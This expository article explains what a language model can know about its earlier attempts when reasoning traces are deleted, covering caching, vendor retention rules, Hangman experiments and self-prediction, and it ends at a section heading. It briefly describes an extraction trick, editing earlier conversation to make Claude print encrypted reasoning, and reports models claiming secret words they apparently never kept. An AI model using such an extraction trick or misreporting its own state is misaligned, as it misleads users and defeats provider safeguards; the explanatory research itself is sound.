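# Can a language model know what it tried when its earlier reasoning has been removed?

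## What a language model can see of its earlier work

A large language model is a program that takes in text, computes what is likely to come next, and builds its answer one small piece at a time. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act, and this text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. With tools, such a model can also run commands and edit files, and one job may take many exchanges with the user. During the job, earlier reasoning sometimes disappears from the text the model reads. What can the model then know about what it tried and whether it worked?

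Most of the answer turns on the context, which is all the text that a model receives when it produces its next output.

### From context to text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers usually written θ. For a context of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the context and repeats the procedure. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides all the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A token that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at temperature 1, and about 5.3 times as likely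 at temperature 0.6. Two runs from the same context can therefore diverge at the first point where several tokens have similar probabilities, and they then diverge further because each run's output becomes part of its context.

During training, a program measures how far the model's output is from a target and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. In ordinary use, the server runs the model and sends back the text without changing the weights. A company may later train a new version on saved conversations, where its terms allow that, but this doesn't affect the session in progress. *Understanding the context window*, an older help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens the context to a working memory and contrasts it with the text used in training.

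OpenAI's *Conversation state*, part of the manual for the company's GPT models, describes each text request as independent and stateless, so the developer sends the history again each time. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, so that the developer sends only the newest message and an identifier. OpenAI still bills every earlier input token in the chain on each request, which is consistent with the server putting the old text back into the context for the model to read again.

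In a later turn, the model can therefore use whatever the harness passes back. The harness is the software that runs the model's tools and controls what enters its context.

### One repair in three turns

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program that reads dates but fails a test. A turn here means everything the model does between one user message and the next, which may include many tool calls.

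In the first turn, the model reasons that the program mishandles time-zone offsets. It also considers using an outside library for the whole job, but drops the idea because the program has to run without one. It edits the offset function and runs the tests. One fails because the result is 13:00 instead of 14:00. The model reports this, and the user replies, "Go on." In the second turn, the model reasons that an error of exactly one hour suggests a problem with daylight saving time. It edits a table of time-zone rules and runs the tests again, and all twelve pass. In the third turn, the user wants the same repair in a second program and asks what the model tried the first time and whether it worked.

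Three kinds of record are relevant to that request. The reasoning trace contains the model's suspicions and the library it rejected. The action history contains the visible replies, edits, commands and tool outputs. Outcome evidence is information from outside the model about whether an attempt worked. Here it consists of the two test reports, which are also part of the action history, but it can come from other sources, such as a user writing "that fixed it".

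| At the start of the third turn | Full record | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning and actions deleted | First attempt withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's first request | present | present | present | present |
| Suspected causes, the rejected library | present | absent | absent | absent for the first attempt |
| Edits and commands | present | present | absent, though the edited files remain on disk | absent for the first attempt |
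| Test reports | present | present | absent, though the model can run the tests again | absent for the first attempt |

A service that drops earlier reasoning typically leaves the actions and their results in place, as in the column headed "Reasoning deleted". In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such deletion on tool-using sessions. They write a turn as a pair (c, s), where c is the reasoning and s the actions and the answer. Deletion replaces the pair with (⊥, s), where ⊥ marks an empty place. In the date example, the model can still read both edits, the 13:00 error and the twelve passes. It can also work out a fair amount of the lost reasoning, since an edit to the offset function makes little sense unless the model suspected the offset. But it rejected the library idea before acting on it, so no action points to that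 idea, and the model may well propose it again.

If the harness deletes the actions too, the pair becomes (⊥, ⊥) and only the user's messages remain. From "Go on", the model can infer that there was earlier work. The files still contain both edits, and if the model opens them and runs the tests, it will see that the program now works. It won't learn that the first run failed unless a log outside the context recorded it.

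A withheld attempt leaves less again. Say that after the first failure the user presses a rewind button, which puts both the files and the conversation back to where they were before the model started. The model then begins from the original request. The list of turns now has no empty place where the attempt used to be, and the context is the same, token for token, as if nobody had tried anything. (A rewind that forgot to restore the files would leave a stray edit behind. The model could notice it, but could not tell from the edit alone who had made it.)

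A language model can sometimes tell whether its earlier work succeeded without knowing everything it tried. If only the reasoning has been removed, the model can fully determine whether the work succeeded and can identify most of what it tried. If all that remains is a user's "that fixed it", the model can still tell that the work succeeded, but it can identify hardly any of what it tried. Conversely, if a harness kept the reasoning but dropped the tool results, the model could see its plan to edit the offset function but not how the edit turned out.

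### Stored activations

While a model reads, it computes activations, which are lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer of the network, that it uses to process later tokens. Servers often store these activations so that they don't have to recompute them when the next request begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching. The activations for the model's first reply depended on the reasoning just before it, so storing them might seem to carry information from the deleted reasoning into later turns.

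The server's stored activations do not preserve removed reasoning for the model to use. In models of this kind, the activations at position i depend only on the tokens up to i: hᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ; θ). Suppose a question q is followed by reasoning r and an answer a. The server first computes the activations for a from the sequence q, r, a. When the harness removes r, the sequence becomes q, a. The stored activations for q are still valid, but the server has to recompute those for a because the text before it has changed. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current developer guide to reasoning, gives the same rule for reasoning that its servers drop: the cached text changes from that position onward.

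Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post about the company's coding tool, reports that requests with earlier reasoning removed also missed the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Caches also empty for other reasons, such as an hour without activity. The server then processes the same text again and computes the same numbers, apart from rounding differences. Caching changes how much a request costs and how long it takes, but not what information the model has.

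### What four companies keep

Whether a model can see its earlier reasoning in a later turn depends on the company, the model, and often the harness. These rules changed a lot during 2026.

A language model may be able to read earlier reasoning that its users cannot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all return reasoning in encrypted form. A developer who looks at a Claude transcript may find an empty reasoning field, but the block also carries an encrypted copy of the whole trace. When the harness sends the block back, Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the context. An empty field is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost its reasoning. The readable summary that some users see is written by a different model and is never passed to the model doing the work.

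According to a November 2026 table by Li and colleagues, OpenAI carries earlier reasoning forward within a lineage of models, Anthropic strips old turns on its servers, Google does not check old turns, and DeepSeek's service ignores returned reasoning. The entries for OpenAI and Google match those companies' own pages fairly well, but the entries for Anthropic and DeepSeek need correcting for current models.

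| Company | Reasoning from earlier turns | Ways to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 keeps it by default; older models drop it by default | switching model family or moving to a weaker model; from GPT-6.2, editing earlier text |
| Anthropic | recent models keep it by default; older ones keep only the current turn's | switching to a model that cannot read it; editing earlier text; a harness setting that clears it |
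| Google (Gemini 3) | available if the harness sends it back | a harness that leaves it out, which causes no error |
| DeepSeek | stays in the context after turns with tool calls | turns without tool calls |

In June 2026, OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* still described the service as carrying inputs and outputs from one step to the next and discarding the reasoning. The November edition makes retaining reasoning the default for the GPT-5.6 models and an option on GPT-6.1 Sol. It gives no default for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it recommends for most reasoning work, but each response reports which setting applied. Even with retention on, a conversation loses its reasoning when it moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. On GPT-6.2 and later, it also loses its reasoning if the harness rewrites an earlier tool result. Deleting a whole item or adding new ones at the end does not by itself cause this loss.

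Whether an Anthropic model can see its reasoning from earlier turns depends on the model. According to Anthropic, Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and all Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn. Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic's post on Claude Code, which concerns Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, states that the tool normally keeps reasoning in the conversation history, so that on every later turn Claude can see why it made its edits and tool calls. The post describes a fault that prevented this for a while. Li and colleagues' table, in which Anthropic strips reasoning from old turns, is right about the earlier models. Its entry probably comes from Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, which they list as their source. An older copy of that page says developers can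 let the service strip reasoning from previous turns.

Even older Claude models keep their reasoning between tool calls. A run of calls and results counts as a single turn, and the reasoning stays until the user next writes something other than a tool result. In the date example, an older model would still have its reasoning about time-zone offsets when it read the 13:00 error, and would lose it when the user wrote "Go on." Newer models also write short progress notes between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic's service delivers these notes in the same kind of block as reasoning, so a harness that discards every such block also discards the notes.

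In August 2026, Anthropic added a further restriction. Someone who edits the conversation before a reasoning block can get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, which is useful for training a rival model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that if the system prompt, tools or messages before a block have changed, the request now fails or, if the developer has chosen this, goes through without the block. The check applies to all accounts that use Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's API, but on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August. The service reports the dropped blocks to the developer. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the amount of text the model writes, as one would expect if it has to redo the reasoning.

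Google leaves more to the harness. Google's *Thought Signatures* requires developers using Gemini 3 to return the encrypted reasoning, or signature, for every step of the current turn that calls a tool, and a request without it fails. Google doesn't check for signatures from earlier turns, but Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* tells developers to return those too if the model is to keep its full context across turns. A harness that omits them would lose the earlier reasoning without any error message. These rules are for Gemini 3, and those for Gemini 4, which Google announced at the end of September, may differ.

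DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models return their reasoning as plain text, handles earlier reasoning differently depending on whether the model used a tool. If the model used no tool between two user messages, the service ignores the reasoning in later turns, as the table shows. If it did use one, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* requires the developer to send the reasoning back in all later turns. The second rule applies to the date repair because the model used a tool there.

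Current rules mostly favour keeping the reasoning in long jobs with tools, where the question of past attempts matters most. The exceptions are older models, harnesses that clear or rewrite history, and changes of model in mid-session. Li and colleagues write mainly about services that forward one conversation to several companies' models, and they describe full deletion as the common cautious practice there. This is plausible because only the issuer of encrypted reasoning can read it, but they don't say how many sessions are affected.

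### The claim about guessing

In a November 2024 forum exchange, one participant claimed that a model cannot know what it tried unless it can accurately guess what it would have said. The participant accepted that a model will probably see its past reasoning, and limited the claim to attempts the model is not shown.

The claim is false without that limit. In the third turn of the date repair, the model's earlier reasoning is gone, but the model can still read its edit to the offset function, so it doesn't have to guess that it made the edit.

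The claim holds up much better for a withheld attempt. Neither the weights nor the context contains any trace of the attempt, and any stored activations belong to text that the model no longer receives. Apart from stray evidence such as an unrestored file, the model has only self-prediction, a forecast of what it would output for a given input. It is unusually well placed to make this forecast because it has the same weights as the model that made the attempt and, after the rewind, the same context. But it doesn't have the results of the random draws that produced the attempt. Its forecast will usually be right if nearly every run would have started with the offset function, but often wrong if the runs would have split among several approaches, even if the model accurately estimates how likely each approach was.

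Guessing also gives the model less information than the claim suggests. Even if the model could predict perfectly what it would have tried, it couldn't tell from that prediction whether it had made an attempt, because the context after a rewind is identical to that of a first try. Nor could it tell whether an attempt had worked, since that also depended on the test and the program.

Limiting this to withheld attempts is slightly too narrow, though. The outside library that the model considered and dropped in the first turn doesn't appear in any file or command. Once the harness deletes the reasoning, the model can't recover that idea even from a complete action history, so on that one point it is guessing about itself just as it would after a rewind.

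## Hangman without a stored word

In the date repair, deleting the reasoning permanently removed only one idea, the outside library. Other tasks, such as Hangman, depend entirely on an idea that can be lost this way. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter, and a guesser asks about letters one at a time. If the host is a language model that chose the word in its reasoning trace, deleting the trace removes the word but leaves every visible move.

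Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, recorded such a game in November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3, whose chat interface shows a summary of the model's reasoning. According to the summary for the first turn, Gemini chose GALAXY. In its visible reply, it said it had a word in mind and showed six blanks. The user then asked whether there was an A. GALAXY has two, but according to the summary for the second turn the secret word was JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. A summary isn't the reasoning trace itself, but it is hard to see how summarising could turn GALAXY into JUNGLE or the reverse.

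If the interface had dropped the earlier reasoning, as seems likely, the context for the second reply contained only the user's request, the claim to have a word, six blanks and the question about A. JUNGLE fits all of that as well as GALAXY does. The reply then became part of the action history, where it rules out GALAXY for the rest of the game. Anyone, including Gemini, who later used the transcript to work out which word Gemini had first picked would exclude the right answer. The edit to the offset function in the date repair was good evidence about the deleted reasoning because that reasoning had produced it, whereas this reply came from new reasoning about a different word.

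GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played along in the same way. GPT-5.1 denied that its five-letter word had an A, and Sonnet placed an A in its seven-letter word. GPT-5.1 wrote no reasoning trace for this request, so it may never have had a word at all. A lost word and a word that never existed leave the same visible text, and the model can't tell from that text which of the two happened. When the user asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation, all three models said no. The question had practically asked for that admission, however, and none of them had volunteered it earlier. (Whether models give accurate accounts of real work is a separate matter, for a later section.)

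### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues argue that no amount of skill would have helped. They write xₜ for the user's message in round t, yₜ for the reply, and Hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ) for the public history, which is everything both sides have said so far. Their theorem uses four definitions:

- A *public-only chat agent* draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on the public history and the new message: yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
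- In a *private state interactive task*, the agent privately chooses a secret s from a set D at the start. It must then answer each message according to a deterministic rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, the rule gives the positions of the guessed letter in the word.
- An agent is *consistent* if, for some fixed secret s in D, its reply in every round equals R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- An agent satisfies *secrecy* if some other secret in D also fits the public history, in every round before the rules of the task pin the secret down.

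The theorem is that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both secrecy and consistency when D has at least two members.

For the proof, suppose that secrecy holds and that GALAXY and JUNGLE both fit the history so far. Some question must have different correct answers for the two words, because two different words of the same length differ in at least one position. One such question is "Is there an A?" The rule requires the agent to show an A in the second and fourth places if the secret is GALAXY, and to say no if it is JUNGLE. The agent has the same history and the same question either way, so it draws its reply from the same distribution π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). That distribution can't give probability 1 to two different replies, so the agent must sometimes be wrong for at least one of the words. Answering at random doesn't help, since an agent that says no half the time is wrong at least half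 the time if the word is GALAXY. The agent could avoid this only by putting enough into the public history to rule out one of the words, which would give the secret away.

A model is a public-only chat agent if it has no private notes and its harness deletes its reasoning after every turn. Baldelli and colleagues apply the theorem to reasoning models in general, on the grounds that standard chat services discard the reasoning between turns. But the theorem doesn't cover the newer models that keep their reasoning, since their replies can depend on that hidden text.

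### Words that need no record

The proof has a gap, and the theorem as worded is false, because a model that always plays PLANET meets all four definitions. It can work the word out again in every round without having stored it, so its replies depend only on the public history. The host is consistent because all its replies fit one fixed secret. It also meets the above definition of secrecy, because other words fit the blanks until the guesses have eliminated them. A user who has played before will soon notice the pattern, but the definition covers only what the rules and the history leave open, not what the user knows of the host's habits. The task requires the agent to choose a secret privately, but nothing in the definition requires the choice to vary.

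The definition of consistency is too weak for the proof because it only requires the agent to answer correctly "for some fixed secret". The argument works if the definition instead requires the agent to answer correctly for whichever secret it actually chose, when it might have chosen any of several.

The theorem requires a history after which at least two separable secrets have positive probability, P(s | Hₜ) > 0. A word that varies from game to game doesn't guarantee this. For example, a host could take the first letter of the user's opening message and play the first dictionary word that begins with it. The word would change with the message, but the host could still recompute it in every round. No model can recompute a choice that would still vary if all the visible text stayed the same. Sampling can produce such a choice, because the word may depend on random draws made while the model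 wrote the deleted reasoning.

The size of the loss depends on how predictable the choice was. Suppose a model chooses PLANET in 90% of games and PUZZLE in the other 10%. The harness deletes the reasoning, and the user asks whether the word contains a Z. If the model answers "no", which fits PLANET, with probability q, it answers "yes", which fits PUZZLE, with probability at most 1 − q. It is then right in at most 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of games. This is largest at q = 1, where it equals 0.9, so the model does best by always answering "no", which is wrong in one game out of ten.

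The guesser would notice nothing wrong in that tenth game, because every reply would fit PLANET and the host would reveal PLANET at the end. A host could also answer without choosing a word, as long as each reply left at least one dictionary word that fit. Its finished transcript would look like that of a host that had chosen a word. So it is much easier for a host to give consistent replies than to know which word it chose.

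Real models have favourite words. When Baldelli and colleagues' models had to reveal a secret, GPT-OSS 120B most often gave "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B most often gave "python". *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case. The prompt asks a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, a scripted line confirms that it has done so, and the next question asks whether the number is i. Huang and colleagues asked each of the ten questions 200 times, each time in a separate conversation. If a model picks a number beforehand and answers truthfully, it says yes to question i as often as it picked i, so the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05. Those models said no to nearly everything, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they were responding to the low odds of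 any single guess being right.

A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a total of 1.085. At temperature 0.1 its total was 0.985, of which the number 7 contributed 0.895. A host who always picks 7 would produce nearly the same result without having to remember anything. A total near 1 is therefore not evidence that a model has stored a number, although a total far from 1 is good evidence that a truthful model has not. This version of GPT-4o did not use any such rule reliably either. With numbers from 1 to 3 its total was 2.18, so it often accepted more than one number, and with numbers from 1 to 20 its total was 0.08.

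### Fifty games with a fork

Baldelli and colleagues tested what models do without a record by running full games with four open models that reason before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-OSS in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 in sizes of 32 and 235 billion. A simple program played the guesser and favoured common letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was one particular word and allowed only yes or no. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that fitted the blanks and the guesses equally well. No branch contained the answers from another.

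A game counted as self-consistent if the model kept the word out of the public dialogue, said yes to the word it revealed and said no to the other four. The test checks whether separate replies from one transcript agree with each other, not whether they match the word in the original reasoning, so a host that always chose PLANET would pass.

The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory, at temperature 0.3. The table gives the percentage of self-consistent games. In the notes columns, the model has a short private text that it can rewrite. The last column gives the range across four existing memory systems.

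| Task and model | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning kept | Notes updated every turn | Notes updated when the model decides | Memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 50 | 0–6 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 72 | 6–14 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 2–6 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 78 | 2–8 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 70 | 46 | 0–4 |
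| Medical, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 96 | 50 | 2–50 |
| Medical, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 8–20 |
| Medical, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 56 | 26 | 6–28 |

No model played more than six good games of Hangman out of fifty when its reasoning was deleted, while every model played at least 41 when it was kept. The models that kept their reasoning were also prompted to use it, but that prompt couldn't have supplied a word. The low scores show that having a favourite word helped little in practice. To benefit from one, a model would have to work out its usual choice and compare it with the candidate in each question, but it could easily say yes just because the candidate fit every blank.

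The four memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) did no better than plain deletion because they save and search the public conversation. In one game, Mem0 had stored that the user wanted to guess the letter h and that the game allowed six lives. The secret word had never appeared in the dialogue, so a search could not find it.

### Private notes

Baldelli and colleagues call the notes in the table a private working memory. The harness keeps a block of text with sections for goals, facts and current observations, puts it into the system prompt at every turn and hides it from the user. One model's notes recorded the secret word "planet", its length of six letters, the five lives left, and the guesses d, a and t. Such notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

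The model must save the word in its notes before its reasoning is removed. In one version, a separate call to the model updates the notes after every reply. This call receives the reasoning, the reply and the old notes, so it can copy out the word. The other version gives the model a tool for editing the notes and lets it decide when to use it. If the model ends its turn without writing down the word, the word is lost. This may be why Qwen3 32B scored 92 percent in Hangman with forced updates and only 12 percent with optional ones.

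The editing method also mattered, at least for the smallest model. In Hangman with forced updates, GPT-OSS 20B scored 76 percent when it rewrote the whole note, 56 percent when it added and deleted lines, and 30 percent when it had to patch particular passages. Qwen3 235B scored 100 percent with all three methods.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 120B with the game forked after two, four, six or eight turns. The model scored 8 to 18 percent without its reasoning, 94 to 100 percent with it, and 96 to 98 percent with notes. The fork after four turns was a new run of a condition already in the table, where the model scored 82 percent with its reasoning kept. It scored at least 94 percent in the new run, a difference of at least six games out of fifty. That could be chance, but it is a reason not to read much into small gaps in the table.

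### Medical cases and kinds of failure

In the medical task, the model chooses a hidden illness and answers yes-or-no questions about symptoms. The final candidates are illnesses that fit the answers so far. Retained reasoning and notes helped three of the models, but less evenly than in Hangman.

Qwen3 32B did badly under every condition, mostly because it leaked the secret by naming the illness in the public dialogue. Baldelli and colleagues conjecture that safety training had pushed it towards openness. A leak counts as a failure in the game, but it doesn't show that the model forgot the illness, since the model can read the name in every later turn. Its score of 16 percent with retained reasoning is therefore a poor measure of what it knew.

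The results for GPT-OSS 120B are harder to explain. It scored 54 percent with its reasoning retained, only slightly more than the 50 percent it scored with Mem0, which had no access to the reasoning. The model often chose sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, so it may sometimes have picked the same illness again without a record, but it could have done that equally well with no memory system, where it scored 26 percent. It scored 96 percent with notes, perhaps because a line that names the illness is easier to use than several turns of reasoning.

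Models without a record failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 120B tended to answer yes to several words in Hangman, including the one it revealed, but it usually rejected all five candidates in the medical task. GPT-OSS 20B mostly rejected every candidate in both tasks. In other games, a model denied the secret it had revealed and confirmed a different one. We would expect all of these failures if the model judged each candidate separately. A yes is plausible for a word that fits the whole board, and a no is plausible because most guesses are wrong. But rejecting all five is a contradiction, because the same model reveals one of them in another branch.

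### Twenty questions, with a probe after each

A fork shows disagreement at a single point in the game, while *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracks it from turn to turn in a version of twenty questions. The model receives a list of ten numbers or ten things, labelled 0 to 9, and must secretly select one. Another model asks yes-or-no questions to find it. After each answer, the researchers copy the dialogue into an isolated context and ask the model for the label of the item it selected. The main game continues without that question or its answer, so neither can affect later turns.

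The drift rate is the number of times the index changes, divided by the number of turns. The table gives the average in percent.

| Model | Ten numbers | Ten things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71 | 33 |

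The paper's introduction gives the lowest rate as 16.77 percent, but the lowest in its detailed results is 11.05 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named a different number at every probe. In nearly all conditions, at least 94 percent of dialogues contained a change. Reasoning had no consistent effect. Claude drifted less in the number game with reasoning, which does not fit Luo and colleagues' suggestion that models overthink that game.

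Drift doesn't always show in the game itself. GPT-4o's index changed in 43 percent of turns with numbers, yet another model acting as judge found no contradictions in its answers. Nor do contradictions prove that a model has lost its target. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick an object and compare it with others on size, weight and similar properties, for up to 250 questions. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When they told it the object at every step, it still did so in 158, and when they also supplied the correct rankings, in 145. The model therefore has other difficulties besides the missing object, although Huang and colleagues read the improvement as confirmation that the missing object was the main one.

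### Why the answers changed at temperature 0

Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the models that held the secret, except for some reasoning variants, such as Claude's, that didn't allow it. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same context gives the same answer, apart from rounding differences. Even so, the model may not name the same index every time.

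However, the context changes with every probe because the dialogue has grown by a question and an answer. Suppose index 3 scores a tenth of a point higher than index 7 after the fourth question. A fifth question can shift both scores slightly and put index 7 ahead. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness of the draw, but doesn't guarantee the same answer when the context changes.

Sometimes the index has to change for the game to stay consistent. Suppose the model answers a probe with index 3, which stands for the number 62. The guesser then asks in the main game whether the number is above 50. The probe answer isn't in that context, so the model may well say no. 62 then no longer fits, and at the next probe the model has to name another number to stay consistent with its public answers.

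Luo and colleagues treat the model's probabilities for the ten indices as its internal belief about the target. But when a model answers without reasoning, its turns contain only yes or no, so the dialogue never names a target. The simplest explanation is that the model selects an index when probed, based on what the dialogue so far makes likely. If a reasoning variant did name a target in its first turn but the harness deleted that reasoning, the probe cannot recover that target either.

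Alternatively, a model's activations might already favour one item as it reads the opening list. The opening text never changes, so the model would compute the same activations for it in every later turn and could use them again. This choice would depend only on visible text, like that of the host who always plays PLANET. But if it had determined the answers, the index would have stayed the same. Either the models made no such choice or the probe's answer didn't follow it, and the drift rates alone don't show which.

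A model could avoid this drift without a record of its choice by always taking the first of the ten items, since the list stays in the context. Luo and colleagues reduced drift in Qwen-2.5-14B by training it with a penalty on differences between its index probabilities at later probes and those at the first. In the number game, its drift rate fell from 37 to 14 percent. But the judge still found contradictions in the model's replies to the guesser in every dialogue, as it had before the training.

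A model can also give a consistent answer about a choice it never made. In another test, Huang and colleagues ask a model to think of four numbers, then lead it through a mathematical trick in which it copies, moves and removes them. The trick ensures that a number set aside early on equals the last number left, whatever the starting numbers were. Scripted replies confirm each step, so the model doesn't write down any numbers along the way. Models that answered directly got a matching pair in at most 26 percent of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, got one in all 150. It had no earlier numbers to remember, so it must have made up four after the final question and worked through the whole trick in that turn.

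## Guessing what one would have said

After a rewind, a model can do little more than guess what it tried by predicting what it would have done. Its runs vary, which limits how often the guess can be right, even if the model knows its own habits perfectly.

### Naming the approach

Suppose a model can approach a task in several ways and takes approach i with probability pᵢ. After a rewind, the user tells the model it has already made one attempt and asks which approach it took. If the model knows all the probabilities, its best guess is the most likely approach, which is correct with probability max pᵢ.

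The model could also do the task again and report the approach it takes this time. The chance that both runs take approach i is pᵢ², so the new run matches the old one with probability Σ pᵢ².

Take eight approaches, A to H. The model takes A with probability 0.4, B with 0.2, C and D with 0.1 each, and the other four with 0.05 each. If it names A, it is right 40 percent of the time. A new run matches the old one with probability

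0.4² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.23,

or 23 percent. On average, a new run can never beat the best guess, because each pᵢ² is at most pᵢ × max p, and these products add up to max p.

Setting the temperature to 0 for the new run doesn't guarantee the most likely approach, because an approach can begin in many ways. Suppose approach A can open with any of ten words, each with a probability of 4 percent, while approach B always opens with the same word, which has a probability of 20 percent. A run at temperature 0 starts with that word and takes approach B, although A is twice as likely overall.

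A harness could instead give the task to many fresh copies of the model and count their approaches. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to biased decisions. Because models are very poor at estimating what they would have decided in a different situation, it lets a model ask a copy of itself. In the example above, one copy would match the original attempt 23 percent of the time. A hundred copies would almost certainly show that A is the most common approach, and guessing A would be right 40 percent of the time. A thousand copies would do no better, because none of them can recover the original random draws.

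### Approach and wording

Taken literally, guessing what one would have said means guessing the exact words. Suppose a reasoning trace is 500 tokens long and the model guesses each token correctly with probability 0.99, given the tokens before it. The probability of guessing the whole trace correctly is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. At 0.95 per token, it is about 7 in a trillion.

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) rely on the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diversity*, which presents a method for training models to find more varied solutions. Their formula raises the probability of a correct trace when that probability is below 1/e, about 37 percent, and would lower it above that point. They consider probabilities above 1/e practically unreachable, because a trace's probability is the product of so many token probabilities.

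But a model doesn't need the exact words to know what it tried. In the date repair, many traces could lead to an edit of the offset function, and the probability of that approach is the sum of their probabilities. An approach can have a probability of 40 percent even if no single trace has a probability close to 1 percent.

*Beyond Policy Rollouts* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics competition. The task is to add up all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9), and the answer is 49. Two correct runs by one model both set k = n + 2 and showed that k must divide 39. They differed mainly in the order of expansion and the intermediate steps, so the same one-line description of the method would fit both. Runs by a differently trained model reached the same condition through different algebra. Whether they took the same approach depends on how finely one distinguishes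 between approaches.

*FlowBalance* (2026) leaves the sorting to a language model, which reads summaries of 16 runs on one problem and groups them by strategy. In one problem, two correct runs used different criteria to show that a solution was unique, which is a bigger difference than the order of some algebra. (Both papers present training methods meant to increase variety, and they picked examples that show it.)

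A guess about a broader group of approaches is more likely to be right but gives less information. If A and B both change the program's code and the other six approaches don't, the guess "I changed the code" is right 60 percent of the time, but it doesn't specify which change the model made.

### How much repeated runs vary

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the differences between runs came from the models.

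The models mostly called the same tools in the same order. Yagubyan scored each pair of runs from 0 to 1, with a higher score when fewer changes would turn one sequence of tool names into the other, and the average was 0.87. The arguments the models gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, agreed less, at 0.69. The final replies were identical in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

Ten runs contained between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences on average, depending on the model, which gives a rough idea of max p. If ten runs contain two different sequences, the more common one accounts for at least five of them. By the same reasoning, an average of 1.6 means the most common sequence covered at least 60 percent of runs on average, and an average of 3.3 means at least 30 percent. Yagubyan also cites a study by Mehta and colleagues, in which agents that answered questions by searching produced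 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences per ten runs.

These tasks were short, with about three tool calls even in the hard ones. A long repair has many more places where two runs can diverge. Vague requests also increased the variation. Agreement between arguments was 0.52 for requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

A model can also reach the same action through different reasoning, which tool sequences don't show. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) compared the redundancy of up to three correct reasoning traces per problem. Redundancy was very stable from run to run for QwQ and Qwen3. It varied more for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its output, which could solve a problem in a short trace on one run and need a long one on the next. Stable redundancy doesn't imply a stable approach, though, since two equally redundant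 traces can use different methods.

How much a model's attempts vary also depends on its training. Fu and colleagues report that their method produced more distinct strategies on problems from a standard mathematics test when the number of correct solutions was held equal. A model trained this way would have more difficulty guessing its own withheld attempts, even if it solved more problems.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example from code. In five runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a function to find the largest item in a list. Three versions called Python's built-in function, and two compared the items in a loop. If those were the true proportions, guessing that a withheld attempt used the built-in function would be right 60 percent of the time, and a new run would match the attempt 52 percent of the time. Five runs give only a rough estimate,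 but they show that even a trivial task can have two common solutions.

### What a leftover edit adds

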